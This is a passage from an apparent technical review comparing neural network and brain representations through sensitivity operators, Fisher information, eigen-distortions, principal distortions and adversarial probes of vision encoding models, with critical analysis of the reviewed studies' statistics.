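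The table also lets us separate the two choices that distinguish S-RAS from MSA. The first and third rows differ only in whether the averaging comes before or after the comparison. Comparing image by image was slightly better with 16 directions but about 25 points worse with 128. This is likely because a layer hardly responds to many of the directions at any single image, and the logarithms of ratios between tiny sensitivities are large and unstable.

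The third and fourth rows differ only in the distance used. Accuracy was 58.5 points lower in the fourth row with 16 random directions and 43.3 points lower with 16 principal components. Part of the drop comes from ignoring gain, so shape-only S-RAS is a fairer comparison for the spectral ratio, but it also outperformed the spectral ratio in every column.

These numbers are only weak evidence against MSA itself, which Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino designed for continuous manifolds, mostly low-dimensional ones. The reduced version averages over 1,024 separate photographs, in families of 16 to 256 directions, where the largest and smallest eigenvalues summarize the rest poorly. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani describe the reduced version as a targeted control, not a full benchmark.

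### Image variance and projection distortion

Larger families generally made S-RAS more accurate. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani relate this improvement to the share of the variance among images that the family retains for principal components, and to √(log N/K) for random directions, where N is the number of images and K the number of directions. The second expression comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and gives the rough order of the relative error in the distances between N points after they are projected onto K random directions and rescaled. With 1,024 images, it falls from 0.66 at 16 directions to 0.095 at 768.

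The two families need different explanations because random directions are interchangeable and principal components are not. Each random direction looks like static, so adding one gives another sample of the same overall sensitivity and reduces the sampling error. Principal components are ordered from broad patterns of light and colour to finer ones, so adding one introduces a kind of change that the family didn't have before.

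This account is plausible, but the plots can't confirm it. Retained variance always rises with K and √(log N/K) always falls, so any accuracy that improves with K will correlate with both. Retained variance also doesn't explain the difference between the families. On average, 768 random directions retain 25% of the variance, while the first 16 principal components of CIFAR-10 retain more than half. Yet the random directions were more accurate, at 85.1% against 77.5%. A better test would compare the leading principal components with an equal number of later ones, which would change the retained variance while keeping K fixed.

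Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani warn against treating the random families as increasingly accurate approximations of one fixed object, because each family defines its own comparison. This warning is in some tension with an explanation based on projection distortion, which does treat them that way.

### Gratings in mouse visual cortex

The mouse experiment replaces pixel directions with the orientation, spatial frequency and phase of a grating. The recordings come from calcium imaging, in which active neurons become brighter under a microscope. The full dataset covers more than 63,000 neurons in six visual areas, according to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*.

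A recording has no formula to differentiate, so Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani estimated its sensitivity operator from trials:

1. They subtracted each cell's baseline activity from its response, then averaged over all trials with the same grating. This gave 120 average patterns of activity.
2. They estimated the slope for each variable from the two neighbouring gratings. The lowest and highest spatial frequencies have a neighbour on only one side, which leaves 72 gratings with a complete set of slopes.
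3. They subtracted the average pattern from each trial and used what remained, pooled over all gratings, to estimate a single noise covariance Σ. Before inverting Σ, they applied Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls a noisy covariance estimate towards a simpler matrix.
4. They computed JᵀΣ⁻¹J at each of the 72 gratings and averaged the results, which gave a 3-by-3 Fisher matrix for the recording.

Fisher information grows with the number of cells, so a recording with many cells would match other large recordings regardless of brain area. To prevent this, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani drew 100 random subsets of 60 cells from each recording and averaged the resulting matrices. For the test of cortical depth, which used only the primary visual cortex, they drew 45 cells at a time.

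For each recording, they then ranked the recordings from other mice by S-RAS. A match was correct if the top-ranked recording came from the same area, or from the same depth in the second test. Excluding recordings from the same mouse matters because they could resemble each other for reasons unrelated to area. The table gives the share of correct matches.

| Comparison | Area | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
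| Orientation, frequency and phase | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Frequency and phase | 0.500 | in a chart only |
| Orientation and phase | 0.486 | 0.569 |
| All three, shape only | 0.259 | 0.397 |
| All three, without noise covariance | 0.222 | 0.293 |
| Linear CKA | 0.288 | 0.483 |
| Chance, with equal groups | 0.167 | 0.250 |

For area, S-RAS with all three variables was clearly better than CKA (q = 0.0008, permutation test corrected for multiple comparisons). For depth, CKA was slightly better. In both tests, at least one pair of variables gave higher accuracy than all three together. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani suggest that adding a variable can dilute the signal if the populations' responses to it vary for reasons unrelated to area or depth.

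Besides top-match accuracy, a score can be judged by the probability that a pair of recordings from the same area scores higher than a pair from different areas, where 0.5 is chance. Shape-only S-RAS was the best by this measure, at 0.604, compared with 0.567 for CKA, although CKA had the higher top-match accuracy. All the published values are below 0.61, so even the best score only weakly separates same-area pairs from different-area pairs.

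### Leaving out the noise

Without the noise covariance, accuracy fell by about half for area and most of the way to chance for depth. One reason may be that a cell's brightness depends partly on how much fluorescent indicator it produces, so the scale of the calcium signal can differ between mice. If every signal in a recording doubles, including the noise, J doubles and Σ quadruples. JᵀΣ⁻¹J stays the same, but JᵀJ quadruples, so two mice with identical tuning could score as low as 0.25 against each other.

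Another result fits this explanation. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani trained a classifier to decide whether two recordings came from the same area, using several activation-based and predictive scores. The classifier scored 0.589 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Adding the score from JᵀJ barely changed the result (0.588), but adding its shape-only version, which ignores the signal's scale, raised it to 0.632. Shape-only Fisher information raised it further, to 0.646.

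Scale may not be the only reason. Replacing Σ with the identity discards both the cells' individual noise levels and the correlations between cells. Dropping only the correlations would show which of them matters, but Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani do not report that test.

Estimates of Fisher information that include the noise covariance are too high when data are limited. In *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015) attribute this to two steps in the calculation. Squaring an estimated slope turns errors of either sign into a positive contribution, and inverting an estimated covariance inflates the result further. Their formula implies that the inversion alone roughly doubles the estimate with 50 neurons and 50 trials per stimulus. Kafashan and colleagues therefore used a bias-corrected estimate.

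Pooling the noise over 120 gratings should make the inversion error small in the mouse experiment, but it does not reduce errors in the slopes. We can adapt the formula to estimate their effect. With N cells, T trials per grating, and a distance Δ between the two neighbouring gratings along a variable, slope errors add about 2N/(TΔ²) to that variable's diagonal entry. The distance is π/3 radians for orientation, 2 octaves for frequency and half a cycle for phase. For any number of trials, the addition for phase is therefore about 4 times that for orientation and 16 times that for frequency.

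The addition is nearly the same for every recording with the same numbers of cells and trials, so it makes all recordings look more alike. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani describe no correction for it. It also affects their reliability check, in which they split each recording's trials into halves and compared the two Fisher matrices. The average S-RAS was 0.941 for the area recordings and 0.932 for the depth recordings. Both halves contain the same addition, however, so even cells whose activity did not depend on the gratings would probably score close to 1.

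### How large the differences are

Every area accuracy in the table is a whole number divided by 212, and every depth accuracy is a whole number divided by 58, so the area test probably used 212 recordings and the depth test 58. If so, frequency and phase gave 106 correct area matches and all three variables gave 97, while orientation and phase gave 33 correct depth matches and all three variables gave 27.

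A difference of six recordings is weak evidence. If dropping spatial frequency corrected six matches and spoiled none, a sign test would give p = 0.03. If it corrected 12 and spoiled six, p would be 0.24. Both p-values also need adjusting for selection, because the three variables have seven possible subsets, and Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani singled out the best ones after seeing the results. They report no significance test for these subsets. Choosing a subset using half of the mice and testing it on the other half would avoid the selection bias.

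The chance levels assume that each area or depth contributes equally many recordings. If one area supplied 40% of the recordings and the other five supplied 12% each, a recording picked at random would come from the right area 23% of the time, and the 0.222 obtained without the noise covariance would be no better than chance.

A correct match for area or depth may also partly be a match for cell type, because the Allen Institute used genetically modified mouse lines in which only certain types of neuron produce the indicator. *Neuron populations across layer 2-6 in the mouse visual cortex* describes one line that labels cells in layer 6 and another that labels cells in layers 2/3 and 4. Data from the layer 6 line are also missing for three of the six areas. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani exclude matches within a mouse, but describe no control for the mouse line.

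### Accuracy is not agreement

Even a large, reliable difference in accuracy would not show whether two particular networks agree under one family and disagree under another, because accuracy depends only on which candidate ranks first. If corresponding layers scored 0.30 and all other pairs scored 0.29, accuracy would be 100%, even though no two layers had similar sensitivities.

Accuracy and disagreement can also move in opposite directions. Removing a variable never increases the affine-invariant distance between two recordings, apart from small effects of the term that S-RAS adds. Accuracy can still rise or fall, because some distances shrink more than others. In the example below, the operators are diagonal, and each entry is the factor by which a candidate's squared sensitivity differs from that of the recording we want to match.

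| Candidate | Orientation | Frequency | Phase | S-RAS, all three | S-RAS, frequency and phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same area | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Different area | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The wrong candidate ranks first when all three variables are included, but the right one ranks first when orientation is left out. The similarity between the query and the wrong candidate is 0.50 in both cases, so the match can change from wrong to right without any pair going from agreement to disagreement.

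Low accuracy can also be due more to the score than to the networks. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of predicting one network's activity from another's. The networks were simulated models of mouse vision that differed only in their random seeds and training order. Matching individual units separated the layers poorly because it gave low similarity even to corresponding layers. A flexible seven-layer network predicted corresponding layers well, but it also predicted the wrong layers well enough to make them hard to tell apart. They therefore judge a method both by how well it separates areas and by how accurately it predicts responses in the same area of another animal.

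*Measuring the Measures* (2025) found a similar effect of flexibility when it scored how well different measures group models by family. On a scale from −1 to 1, RSA scored 0.56, Procrustes 0.21 and unrestricted linear prediction 0.13. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) likewise found that more permissive mappings separated regions of the human visual cortex less well, and that combining several measures separated them best.

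Another way to evaluate a score is to check it against behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tests whether networks that a measure rates as different also differ in function, such as accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. On one set of networks, none of the measures did significantly better than chance. Unlike a test based on a layer's position in a network, this approach could show which perturbation family best predicts a given difference in behaviour.

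One could test the family's effect on agreement directly by computing S-RAS for each pair of representations under both families and checking for pairs whose scores differ by more than the estimation error. The layer-matching experiment already has the data needed, with 8 corresponding layers in each of 45 pairs of networks. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani publish average similarity matrices for both families but don't compare the two scores pair by pair.

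### Later work

We found no independent replication of either experiment. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats the layer test with ten CIFAR-10 networks and finds that a score based on latent functional maps behaves much like CKA. It doesn't vary a perturbation family, so it is evidence that the test is useful but not evidence for the S-RAS results.

The closest related evidence comes from Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*. They fitted two types of deep network to the responses of 50 macaque neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, and 50 in V4, a later visual area. For each network, they found the image changes with the most Fisher information, then measured how well these changes aligned between networks. The changes aligned less between two types of network fitted to the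 same area than between networks of one type fitted to different areas. They also looked like fine-grained noise, which suggests they reflected the choice of network more than the neurons.

Azeglio and colleagues then used a different matrix, which combines Fisher information computed after adding increasing amounts of noise to the image. This matrix gives more weight to changes that are common among natural images. It reversed the earlier order, making networks fitted to the same area the more similar ones. The experiment is closer to a direct test than identification accuracy is, because the most similar pairs change while the fitted networks stay the same. But the new matrix also measures how well neurons distinguish images that are far apart, so the different weighting of small changes may not be the only cause of the reversal.

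## Distortions computed to separate networks on a single image

The perturbation families in the layer-matching and mouse experiments came from random draws, image statistics or grating parameters. Researchers can also compute perturbations from the networks themselves. Each method below does this for one image at a time, producing two small changes to the image, called distortions. These methods began as tests of models of human vision. An experimenter can measure a person's sensitivity to only a few distortions, so the choice matters a great deal.

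### The most and least noticeable changes for one network

Berardino and colleagues defined a network's eigen-distortions as the fixed-size changes to its input that alter its response most and least. With independent noise, these are the eigenvectors of the pullback metric G with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, λmax and λmin. For the first toy network, they are the sum and the difference of the inputs, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. For an ideal observer of the network's noisy activity to detect both distortions equally well, the least noticeable one must be √(λmax/λmin) times as large as the most noticeable one, which is three times for this network.

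Finding these eigenvectors requires multiplying G by an image, but not storing G. The search starts from random noise, multiplies it by G, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the part of the image along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. In the toy network, each step multiplies the ratio of the sum part to the difference part by 9. To find the least noticeable distortion, Berardino and colleagues run the same search after subtracting λmax from every diagonal entry of G, which makes the smallest eigenvalue the one furthest from zero.

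Berardino and colleagues tested the predictions on people, using six photographs. A person's threshold was the distortion strength at which they picked out the distorted image 75% of the time. If a model resembles human vision, its two distortions should have very different thresholds, so the researchers scored each model by the logarithm of the ratio of those thresholds.

Three of the models were trained on a database of human ratings of distorted images. One was a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, and another was a reweighted version of VGG16, an image classifier. The third imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay between the eye and the visual cortex, and had only 12 parameters. On database ratings held out from training, their correlations with human judgement were nearly equal, at 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82 respectively. But when 19 people viewed the eigen-distortions,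 which were computed from the models themselves, the LGN model did substantially better than the other two.

A separate test with 10 people compared the layers of VGG16. People found it easier to see distortions that deeper layers responded to strongly, but they also generally found it easier to see distortions that those layers barely responded to. The early layers matched human vision better.

### The largest disagreement between two networks

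Two networks can have the same eigen-distortions but differ in their sensitivity to other distortions. For example, if their metrics are diag(100, 9, 1, 0.01) and diag(100, 1, 9, 0.01), both have eigen-distortions along the first and last coordinates, and they are equally sensitive to each. Along each of the two middle coordinates, their squared sensitivities differ ninefold.

Zhou, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, therefore look for the distortions on which two models disagree most. In terms of sensitivities, these are the changes v that make the ratio

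vᵀG_A v / vᵀG_B v

as large and as small as possible. They are generalised eigenvectors, like the ones behind S-RAS and MSA, and in the example they are the two middle coordinates. Feather and colleagues call them generalized eigen-distortions.

A person then sees the original image and both distorted versions, and judges which distortion is more obvious. Zhou and colleagues treat this one judgement as enough to pick the better model for that image. They estimate that fully measuring a person's sensitivity for one image of 100 by 100 pixels would take around 10,000 hours.

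The one-judgement rule can pick the wrong model if both models predict that the same distortion is more obvious. Suppose model A responds ten times as strongly to the first distortion as to the second, and model B responds twice as strongly. A person whose perception matches B exactly will find the first distortion more obvious, yet A wins under the rule. Weakening the first distortion by a factor between 2 and 10 fixes this, because the two models then predict opposite answers.

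Zhou and colleagues applied the method to two autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Both were trained on handwritten digits, one with a penalty that favours sparse weights (L1) and the other with a penalty that favours small, even weights (L2). Each distortion had no first-order effect on one of the autoencoders, so the problem with the rule could not arise. Across 200 images, two participants' judgements favoured the L1 autoencoder 78% and 80% of the time.

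They also compared two models of colour vision that differed only in their noise, using thresholds that David MacAdam published in 1942. MacAdam's measurements took 25,000 trials per observer, while choosing between the two models for a new observer would take 25 trials. The model with Poisson noise tended to be wrong for greens and yellows, and the one with Gaussian noise for purples and reds. A model with both kinds of noise fitted MacAdam's data better than either.

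### Any number of networks

Feather and colleagues extended the idea to larger sets of networks. For network n, let dₙ(u) = √(uᵀGₙu) be the length of its response to a distortion u. The log ratio

log(dₙ(u)/dₙ(v))

measures how much more strongly the network responds to u than to v. The distance between two networks is the absolute difference between their log ratios. The principal distortions of a set of networks are the u and v for which the log ratio has the greatest variance across the set. Multiplying all of a network's activity by a constant doesn't change its log ratio, so differences in gain don't count.

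The principal distortions of two networks are their generalized eigen-distortions. For the toy networks, u is the sum of the inputs and v is the difference. The first network's response to u is three times as long as its response to v, and the second network's response to u is a third as long as its response to v, so the distance is log 9. In general, the largest distance between two networks is ½ log(λmax/λmin), where the λs are the generalized eigenvalues. If m is this distance, then e⁻ᵐ equals the spectral-ratio similarity that MSA computes at that image. The principal distortions are therefore the pair of changes that determines the two networks' MSA similarity on that image.

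With three or more networks, Feather and colleagues search by gradient steps:

1. Start with two distortions, u and v, of a fixed length.
2. For each network, compute Gₙu, Gₙv and rₙ = log dₙ²(u) − log dₙ²(v).
3. For each network, compute gₙ = Gₙu/dₙ²(u), which is the gradient of log dₙ(u).
4. Let r̄ and ḡ be the averages of rₙ and gₙ over the networks. Add η · Σ(rₙ − r̄)(gₙ − ḡ) to u, where η sets the step size. Do the same for v, with its own gradients and the opposite sign.
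5. Rescale u and v to the fixed length and return to step 2.

Each step moves u towards changes that networks with an above-average log ratio respond to more strongly, and away from changes that networks with a below-average log ratio respond to. For the toy networks, take u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (0.6, 0.8), where the coordinates are the sum and difference of the inputs. The response to u is 1.26 times as long as the response to v in the first network and 0.80 times as long in the second. After one step with η = 1, u is about (1, 0.01) and v is about (0.01, 1). The two ratios are then almost exactly 3 and 1/3, the most extreme values possible.

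### Random and computed distortions

Feather and colleagues first applied the method to the LGN model and three simplified versions of it. The full model has two channels, one for light spots and one for dark spots, and adjusts its responses to local brightness and contrast. The simplified versions each have one channel. LGG keeps both adjustments, LG keeps only the adjustment for brightness, and LN has neither.

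All four models had nearly the same log ratio for a pair of random distortions but clearly different log ratios for the principal distortions. The models and the image were the same in both tests, so whether the models agreed depended on the choice of perturbations.

However, the agreement under random distortions is weak evidence of similarity. A random distortion mixes many directions, so a network's squared response to it is usually close to the average over all directions. If a network's sensitivity is spread evenly over 200 directions, its squared responses to random distortions of one size vary by only about 10%. The ratio between two such responses is then close to 1, regardless of which 200 directions the network is sensitive to. Almost any set of networks with widely spread sensitivities would therefore agree on this test.

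### AlexNet and ResNet50

The larger experiments used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and ResNet50, a deeper network with a different design. Feather and colleagues treated each layer as a separate representation and computed new distortions for each of 100 photographs, taking 2,500 gradient steps per photograph. They then added versions of both networks, some trained on stylized images, which keep a photograph's content but replace its textures, and others trained to resist adversarial changes.

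| Networks compared | Layers | What the distortions separated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard AlexNet and ResNet50 | 13 | Architecture |
| The same, plus versions trained on stylized images | 26 | Architecture |
| The same, plus adversarially trained versions instead | 26 | Training type |

In the first comparison, AlexNet was more sensitive to a distortion concentrated on textured or high-contrast parts of the photograph, and ResNet50 to one concentrated on smooth parts, such as a plain sky. The difference persisted when Feather and colleagues trained three copies of each network from different starting weights. Where the distortions fell depended on the photograph's texture rather than its subject. When Feather and colleagues blurred either the foreground or the background, AlexNet's distortion moved to the part that was still sharp.

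Adding a distortion to the photograph also tended to change the label given by the network more sensitive to that distortion, but not the label given by the other network. A similar search separated two more recent designs, EfficientNet and a vision transformer. The transformer's distortion contained a visible grid whose squares were the size of the patches that network divides an image into.

In the third comparison, most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour or to shading around edges. Standard AlexNet and standard ResNet50 were on the same side, although they had been on opposite sides in the first two comparisons. Neither network had changed, so whether they appear alike depends on which other networks are in the set.

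A small example with three networks shows this dependence. Their metrics are diag(9, 1, 1), diag(1, 9, 1) and diag(1, 1, 100). For the first two networks alone, the principal distortions are the first and second coordinates, and the ratios of response lengths are 3 and 1/3. When the third network is included, one distortion is the third coordinate and the other changes the first two coordinates by equal amounts. The first two networks now have the same ratio, 0.45, and the third has a ratio of 10. The new distortions capture the largest difference in the set but no longer distinguish the first two networks.

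Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training dramatically changes local geometry and that training on stylized images does not. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because one pair of distortions captures only the largest source of variation, like the first component of a principal component analysis. A second pair, or a comparison of only the standard and stylized versions of one architecture, might well show an effect of stylized training. They describe how to compute more than two distortions but leave doing so for later work.

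### The worst case and the typical case

The result of a search for the largest disagreement depends only on the two extreme generalised eigenvalues, as in MSA, so it doesn't estimate how much two networks disagree on most changes. Suppose that, on a 224-by-224 colour image, one pair of networks has half of its 150,528 eigenvalues at each extreme. A second pair has the same extremes, but only one eigenvalue is at each, and the rest are midway between them on a logarithmic scale. The principal distortions give the same distance for both pairs, but the typical (root-mean-square) deviation of the log eigenvalues from their average is 274 times smaller for the second.

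The largest disagreement may be infinite. The experiments included ResNet50's last layer before classification, which doesn't respond to most directions in pixel space. If a distortion has no first-order effect on one layer but affects another, the variance of the log ratios is infinite. The published distortions may therefore depend on the search having stopped after 2,500 steps, and a longer search might give larger log ratios. Feather and colleagues report that singular matrices caused no trouble in their experiments, and suggest adding a small multiple of the identity if they do. As with S-RAS, the size of the added term would then limit how large the disagreement could be.

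### Tests on people

An experimenter needs a worst case when the aim is to reject models and each measurement takes a lot of effort. Testing N models with eigen-distortions requires 2N distortions per image. Comparing every pair with generalized eigen-distortions requires N(N − 1), because there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs and each needs two distortions. (Feather and colleagues give N(N + 1), but that would be six distortions for a single pair.) Principal distortions require only two for any number of models. An experimenter could measure a person's log ratio for these two, discard the models furthest from it, and compute a new pair for the rest. If each round removes half of the models, narrowing 64 models to one takes 12 distortions, compared with 128 eigen-distortions.

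This procedure could discard a good model or keep a bad one, because each round compares only one number per model. Feather and colleagues' images may contain an example. They rescaled the two distortions until a model was equally sensitive to both, so that both should look equally strong to a person whose vision matches the model. Judging by eye, they could see both distortions when these were scaled for LGN or LN, but only one when they were scaled for LG or LGG. This would make LN one of the two best models, although its correlation with human ratings was the lowest of the four, at 0.66. Berardino and colleagues also found that eigen-distortions became more accurate as models gained features that LN lacks. LN's ratio may have been close to the human one by chance.

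The only human evidence that Feather and colleagues report on principal distortions is inspection by eye. *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry* (Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the work, still lists experiments with human observers as future work. Human responses to the three methods have therefore been measured only in the two eigen-distortion tests, with 10 and 19 people, and in the test of the autoencoders, with two people.

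### Adversarial probes of brain models

The same approach can test models of brain activity. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) studied encoding models, which pass an image through a fixed network and predict brain responses with a linear readout. They used 14 standard networks and four versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained to different degrees. The brain data came from scans of people viewing photographs and covered three areas that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes, respectively. They fitted the readouts on 485 photographs and tested them on another 515.

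The standard models predicted the responses about equally well. When each model's accuracy was divided by the highest accuracy, the variance across models was only 0.001. McNeal and Ratan Murty then searched for adversarial probes, changes to an image that have limited length and alter a predicted response as much as possible. Their usual limit was 5, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 3 steps out of 255. Pilot data from a discrimination experiment suggested that people couldn't see such changes.

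After nearly two million searches, McNeal and Ratan Murty found that these invisible changes could greatly alter the predictions of the standard models. In one example, a probe moved the predicted response of the face area to a photograph of a face outside its expected range, while shuffled noise of the same size had little or no effect. Adversarially trained models were much more stable. Sensitivity to the probes also varied more across models than accuracy did, which they take as a reason to prefer sensitivity as a criterion. A wide spread makes a measure useful for telling models apart, but doesn't show that the models at one end are more like the brain.

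They also tested whether models were sensitive to the same changes. Probes computed from one standard model had little effect on the others. For each model, they found the 50 pixel directions that most affected its predictions for the 50 best-predicted brain locations. These sets of directions barely overlapped between standard models. Models with almost the same accuracy on photographs therefore relied on different features of the images.

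The adversarially trained models overlapped more with one another, but all four were ResNet-50s, so some of the overlap may come from their shared design. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which each probe was scaled to produce a fixed effect on its own model. Probes from adversarially trained models had to be larger, but they also affected models with other designs more than noise of the same size did. These probes made visible, meaningful changes, such as making part of an image look more or less like a face.

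In an earlier workshop paper, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty found that adversarial training made encoding models more robust but less accurate at predicting brain responses.

None of these results shows how the brain responds to the probes. In slides from November 2025, McNeal marks the brain's true sensitivity as unknown. A model that is too stable would be as wrong as one that is too fragile, and we need brain recordings to find out where the brain lies between them.

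### Tests on recorded neurons

Recordings from monkeys support the adversarially trained models, although the changes to the images were larger. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as models of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The two predicted responses to natural images about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter 10 photographs in 11 graded steps intended to lower or raise a neuron's firing. At the five most reliable recording sites, the average correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.86 for the adversarially trained model and 0.47 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31.

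Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a similar result with five monkeys and ten networks, including adversarially trained vision transformers. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, found the same pattern in human hearing. They synthesized sounds for which two models made different predictions, then scanned people listening to them. The adversarially trained model was much more accurate in every region they tested, an advantage that did not appear with natural sounds.

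*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict neurons' responses well and still fail to control them. Some image features, such as fine detail, vary little among natural images, so a readout can give them the wrong weight without losing much accuracy. Suppose a neuron responds only to one feature, which has variance 1. The fitted readout correctly gives this feature a weight of 1, but it also gives a weight of 2 to an irrelevant feature with variance 0.01. Across natural images, the predictions correlate at 0.98 with the neuron's responses. But an image change computed from the readout alters the irrelevant feature twice as much as the relevant one, so the neuron's response changes by only a fifth of the predicted amount.

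The problem is smaller for images from a better model, because they change the irrelevant feature less. Wang and colleagues note that some models whose own images failed to drive neurons could still predict which images from other models would drive them. A model can therefore fail on distortions computed from it and still be accurate on distortions computed from another model.

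## Directions shared across images, tested with finite changes

Principal distortions are specific to a single image, so every new photograph needs a new search. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani instead look for changes that separate two groups of networks across a class of images, such as all photographs of ships. They compute these changes from derivatives, then apply them at a finite size to images and networks they did not use in the computation.

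### Subtracting one group's sensitivity from another's

For each network, average the pullback metric over the images of one class, restricted to the chosen perturbation family. Averaging again over the networks in each group gives two matrices, G_A and G_B. Their difference is the contrast

ΔG = G_A − G_B.

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀΔGv is group A's average squared response to a small change along v, minus group B's. Its maximum and minimum are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ΔG, and the corresponding eigenvectors are the contrast directions. For the toy networks, in terms of their original inputs, ΔG has rows (0, 8) and (8, 0). The diagonal is zero because the networks agree when only one input changes. The contrast directions change both inputs by equal amounts, either in the same direction (eigenvalue 8) or in opposite directions (eigenvalue −8).

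Because the method subtracts, it favours large absolute differences, whereas S-RAS and MSA use ratios. A direction with squared sensitivities of 100 and 90 has a contrast of 10, while one with 1 and 0.01 has a contrast of 0.99, despite the hundredfold ratio.

Gain also affects the result. In coordinates given by the sum and difference of the inputs, the toy networks' contrast is diag(8, −8). If every output of the first network were four times as large, its operator would be diag(144, 16), and the contrast would be diag(143, 7). The first network would then be more sensitive in every direction, and the bottom eigenvector would only show the direction in which the two networks' sensitivities differed least. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also define a shape-only contrast, which divides each network's operator by its trace before subtracting. Its eigenvalues add up to zero, so unless the two groups'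 average normalized operators are identical, each group has a direction that accounts for a larger share of its sensitivity than of the other group's.

### One direction for many images

A shared direction can never separate two groups more, on average, than directions chosen separately for each image. Let q_x(v) be the contrast along v at image x. Whatever v is, q_x(v) is at most the highest value that any direction reaches at that image. Averaging over images preserves this inequality, so it also holds for the best shared direction:

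max_v E[q_x(v)] ≤ E[max_v q_x(v)].

Shared directions can show no average difference between two networks even when directions chosen for each image do. In the earlier example, the two networks have metrics diag(1.9, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1.9) on one image, and these are swapped on the other. The contrast is therefore diag(1.8, −1.8) on one image and diag(−1.8, 1.8) on the other. Choosing a direction for each image gives 1.8 both times, but the average contrast is zero, so every shared direction gives 0.

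Using a shared direction loses power, but it lets researchers predict effects on images that weren't used to find it. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, had already shown that such predictions can succeed for a single network. They stacked the Jacobians of one layer at 64 images and searched for the single pixel pattern that most changed the layer's activity across all of them. Adding the best pattern for VGG-19, an image classifier, to 50,000 images changed the network's label for 60% of them. No pixel value changed by more than 10 steps out of 255. The patterns also worked reasonably well on other networks.

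### A family of smooth warps

The contrast directions in Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's experiments are smooth warps of CIFAR-10 images. They built the family in four steps:

1. Start with the 72 sine-wave deformations described earlier.
2. Estimate how quickly each deformation changes each of 500 training images, by warping the image half a pixel in either direction and comparing the results.
3. Measure how these changes vary together across the images, and take the principal directions. Each one is a fixed mixture of the 72 deformations.
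4. Keep the first 8, 16, 32 or 64 principal directions. The main results use 32.

These steps don't use any network, so the family doesn't favour either group. However, the steps tend to select warps that change pixel values a lot, and might leave out a subtle warp on which the networks differ.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani test a contrast direction by warping the image along it until the root-mean-square displacement is 0.5 or 1 pixel. One pixel is about 3% of the image's width.

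### Why the changes must be finite

A contrast direction is a prediction made from derivatives, and Feather and colleagues note that such predictions are guaranteed only infinitesimally close to an image. The effect of a very small warp also depends on how software interpolates values between pixels, so Petrini and colleagues used displacements of about one pixel.

Results from Khrulkov and Oseledets show that a large response inside a network need not have a large effect on its output. Among the four VGG-19 layers for which they list results, the pattern that produced the largest response in its own layer changed 52% of labels, while the pattern that produced the smallest response changed 60%. These responses aren't strictly comparable because layers differ in size and scale.

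### The probe score

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani measure the effect on the output by the classification margin, which is the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other class. Logits are the scores that a network converts into probabilities. Adding 1 to the margin multiplies the odds of the correct class against that other class by about 2.7.

For each image and network, they record how much margin each warp removes. They average this loss over the warps that favour group A, both displacement sizes and both signs of the warp, and call the result R⁺. The same average over the warps that favour group B is R⁻, and the probe score is

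s = R⁺ − R⁻.

If the contrast directions work as intended, s should be higher for networks in group A than in group B. The published separation appears to be the difference between the groups' average scores, although Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani do not write out this subtraction.

The score averages the loss in margin over both signs of a warp, so equal and opposite changes cancel. Suppose a network's margin on an image is 5. If a warp in one direction lowers it to 3 and the opposite warp raises it to 7, the average loss is zero. If both warps lower the margin to 3, the average loss is 2. For small warps, the score therefore measures how sharply the margin curves downwards around the original image, not its slope. The sensitivity operator, however, is built from the slopes of the layer's activity. A high score supports the prediction, but a score of zero is compatible with strong first-order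 effects on the margin.

Interpolation may also contribute. With the common bilinear method, shifting an image by half a pixel in either direction averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs the image slightly. The blur is the same for both signs and does not cancel.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

The first test compared ten copies of ResNet-18 with ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani split the networks ten times, each time using five from each group to find the contrast directions and the rest to test them. The contrasts came from 2,000 training images, none of which were among the 500 used for the warp family. The test used 128 images from the test set, about 13 per class, chosen because most of the networks classified them correctly.

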